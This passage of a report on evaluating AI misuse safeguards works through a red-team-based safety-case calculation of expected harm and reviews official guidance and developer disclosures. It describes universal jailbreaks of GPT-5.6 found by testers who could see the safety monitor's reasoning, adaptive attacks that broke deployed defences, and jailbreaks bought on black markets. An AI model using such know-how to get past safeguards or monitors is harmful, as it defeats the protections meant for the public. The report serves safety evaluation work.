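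The cost argument therefore holds for harms that are small, frequent and quick to block. For catastrophic misuse, Nasr and colleagues have the better standard, because too many people can obtain a day of computing and one success may be intolerable. Making attacks more expensive still helps there, since fewer people will search for a weakness and the developer will have more time to find it first. The hypothetical developer in the study by Clymer and colleagues uses price differently, offering rewards for jailbreaks and buying them on black markets whenever they sell for less than a novice might pay.

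### A safety case built on red-team effort

Clymer and colleagues also show how a developer could turn red-team effort into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs argues that a hypothetical AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Experts write harmful requests that represent the ways of causing the harm.
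2. Red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer plots the number of requests each person gets answered against the hours spent, with partial credit for answers less helpful than an unprotected model's.
3. The developer adds the time lost to bans, combines the curves and extends them to longer efforts.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success does.
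5. The developer compares the expected harm with the protected assistant and with no assistant at all.

If a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, then

expected harm = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attempts).

Safeguards enter as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days. Then

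p with safeguards, at r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, at r/Q days.

If 60 days of work with the unprotected assistant give a 2% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes 40 days, the protected assistant gives a 2% chance after 100 days. The assistant's added harm is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. The published formula for the harm with no assistant uses the success probability for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because the added harm could then never be positive.

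In the table's invented example, there are 100 attempts a year, and evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. Someone who spends 300 days therefore gets as far as they would in 150 days with an unprotected assistant.

| Time spent | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, unprotected assistant | Chance of success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
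| 30 days | 80 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 100 days | 15 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| 300 days | 5 | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.065** | **1.35** | **0.40** |

The unprotected assistant adds about 1.29 expected successes a year and the protected one about 0.34, so the safeguards remove roughly three-quarters of the added harm. The five most persistent people account for more than 60% of what remains. If there were ten of them, the total with safeguards would rise from 0.40 to 0.65. Such people are rare, so the experts who estimate their number have little data. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values.

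The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated harm is below the threshold, continues red teaming after release, and corrects any dangerous rise within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example values, the expected harm took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to complete their projects.

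The assumption most likely to fail is that the jailbreak leaves the number and timing of attempts unchanged. In the invented example, losing all protection raises expected successes from 0.40 to 1.35 a year if there are still 100 attempts. If news of the jailbreak triples the number of attempts, expected successes rise to about 4 a year, and the threshold could be reached well before three months have passed. The developer also has to know that the jailbreak exists. A group that keeps one private could use it for as long as the monitoring misses it.

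The safety case also depends on the red-teamers being more competent than the average novice. Their credentials, pay and resources are reasonable evidence of this, and testing the red-teamers on systems with planted weaknesses would add a measured success rate. But a novice with a shared jailbreak benefits from its inventor's skill, so the comparison should include the best attack in circulation. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks during deployment.

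This argument covers only novices. For the cybersecurity campaigns that Anthropic reported, a developer would also need to estimate the number, persistence and skill of professional groups.

### Official guidance and published disclosures

NIST, the American standards agency, says in draft guidance on foundation models that misuse risk depends partly on malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints.

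Britain's AI Security Institute, in a summary of its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute says that naming the threat actors and assumptions in the first step is valuable. It also recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. A developer who followed these steps would have most of the entries for the template. The summary sets no minimum strength for the testers, so the developer still has to show that the testers match the attackers it named.

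The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A signatory is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied.

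Independent testing protects against a developer that prefers weak tests, but independent testers may still be weak attackers. In Gray Swan's contest, three-quarters of the participants were outsiders who broke nothing. The exemption for similar models is also risky because it judges similarity partly by benchmark performance, which predicts resistance to attack poorly. Even versions of one model can differ in resistance, as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 did. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, a developer that relies on the exemption should at least run the same adaptive attack on both models.

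FAR.AI published its leaderboard alongside a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of defences that other developers already run in production. Such a standard is easier to check than a red team's strength, since an auditor can see whether a filter is present. But nearly all the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were present and working as designed, so checking that defences are present cannot replace testing them.

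Recent disclosures contain more about attackers than the guidance would lead a reader to expect, though different developers fill in different parts of the template. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed the computing time that its automated search used. The published account of the UK AI Security Institute's tests covers what the testers could see and roughly how long they took. A claim based on those tests would read:

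In mid-2026, expert testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they could see immediately how the filters had labelled each message.

Because the testers succeeded, this claim sets a minimum for what such attackers can do. Someone who read only the earlier claim about FAR.AI's random combinations would get a very different impression of the model.

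The figures published for Claude Opus 4.6 are most useful for judging how the number of attempts affects an attacker's success. They include success rates on a graphical interface for one attempt and for 200, so a reader can estimate what an attacker with 50 attempts might achieve. A reader cannot make a similar estimate for GPT-5.6 from the statement that experts often needed only hours, or use the Opus figures to estimate how much knowing the safeguards would help an attacker. Readers therefore cannot tell from these disclosures which developer's model is harder to break.
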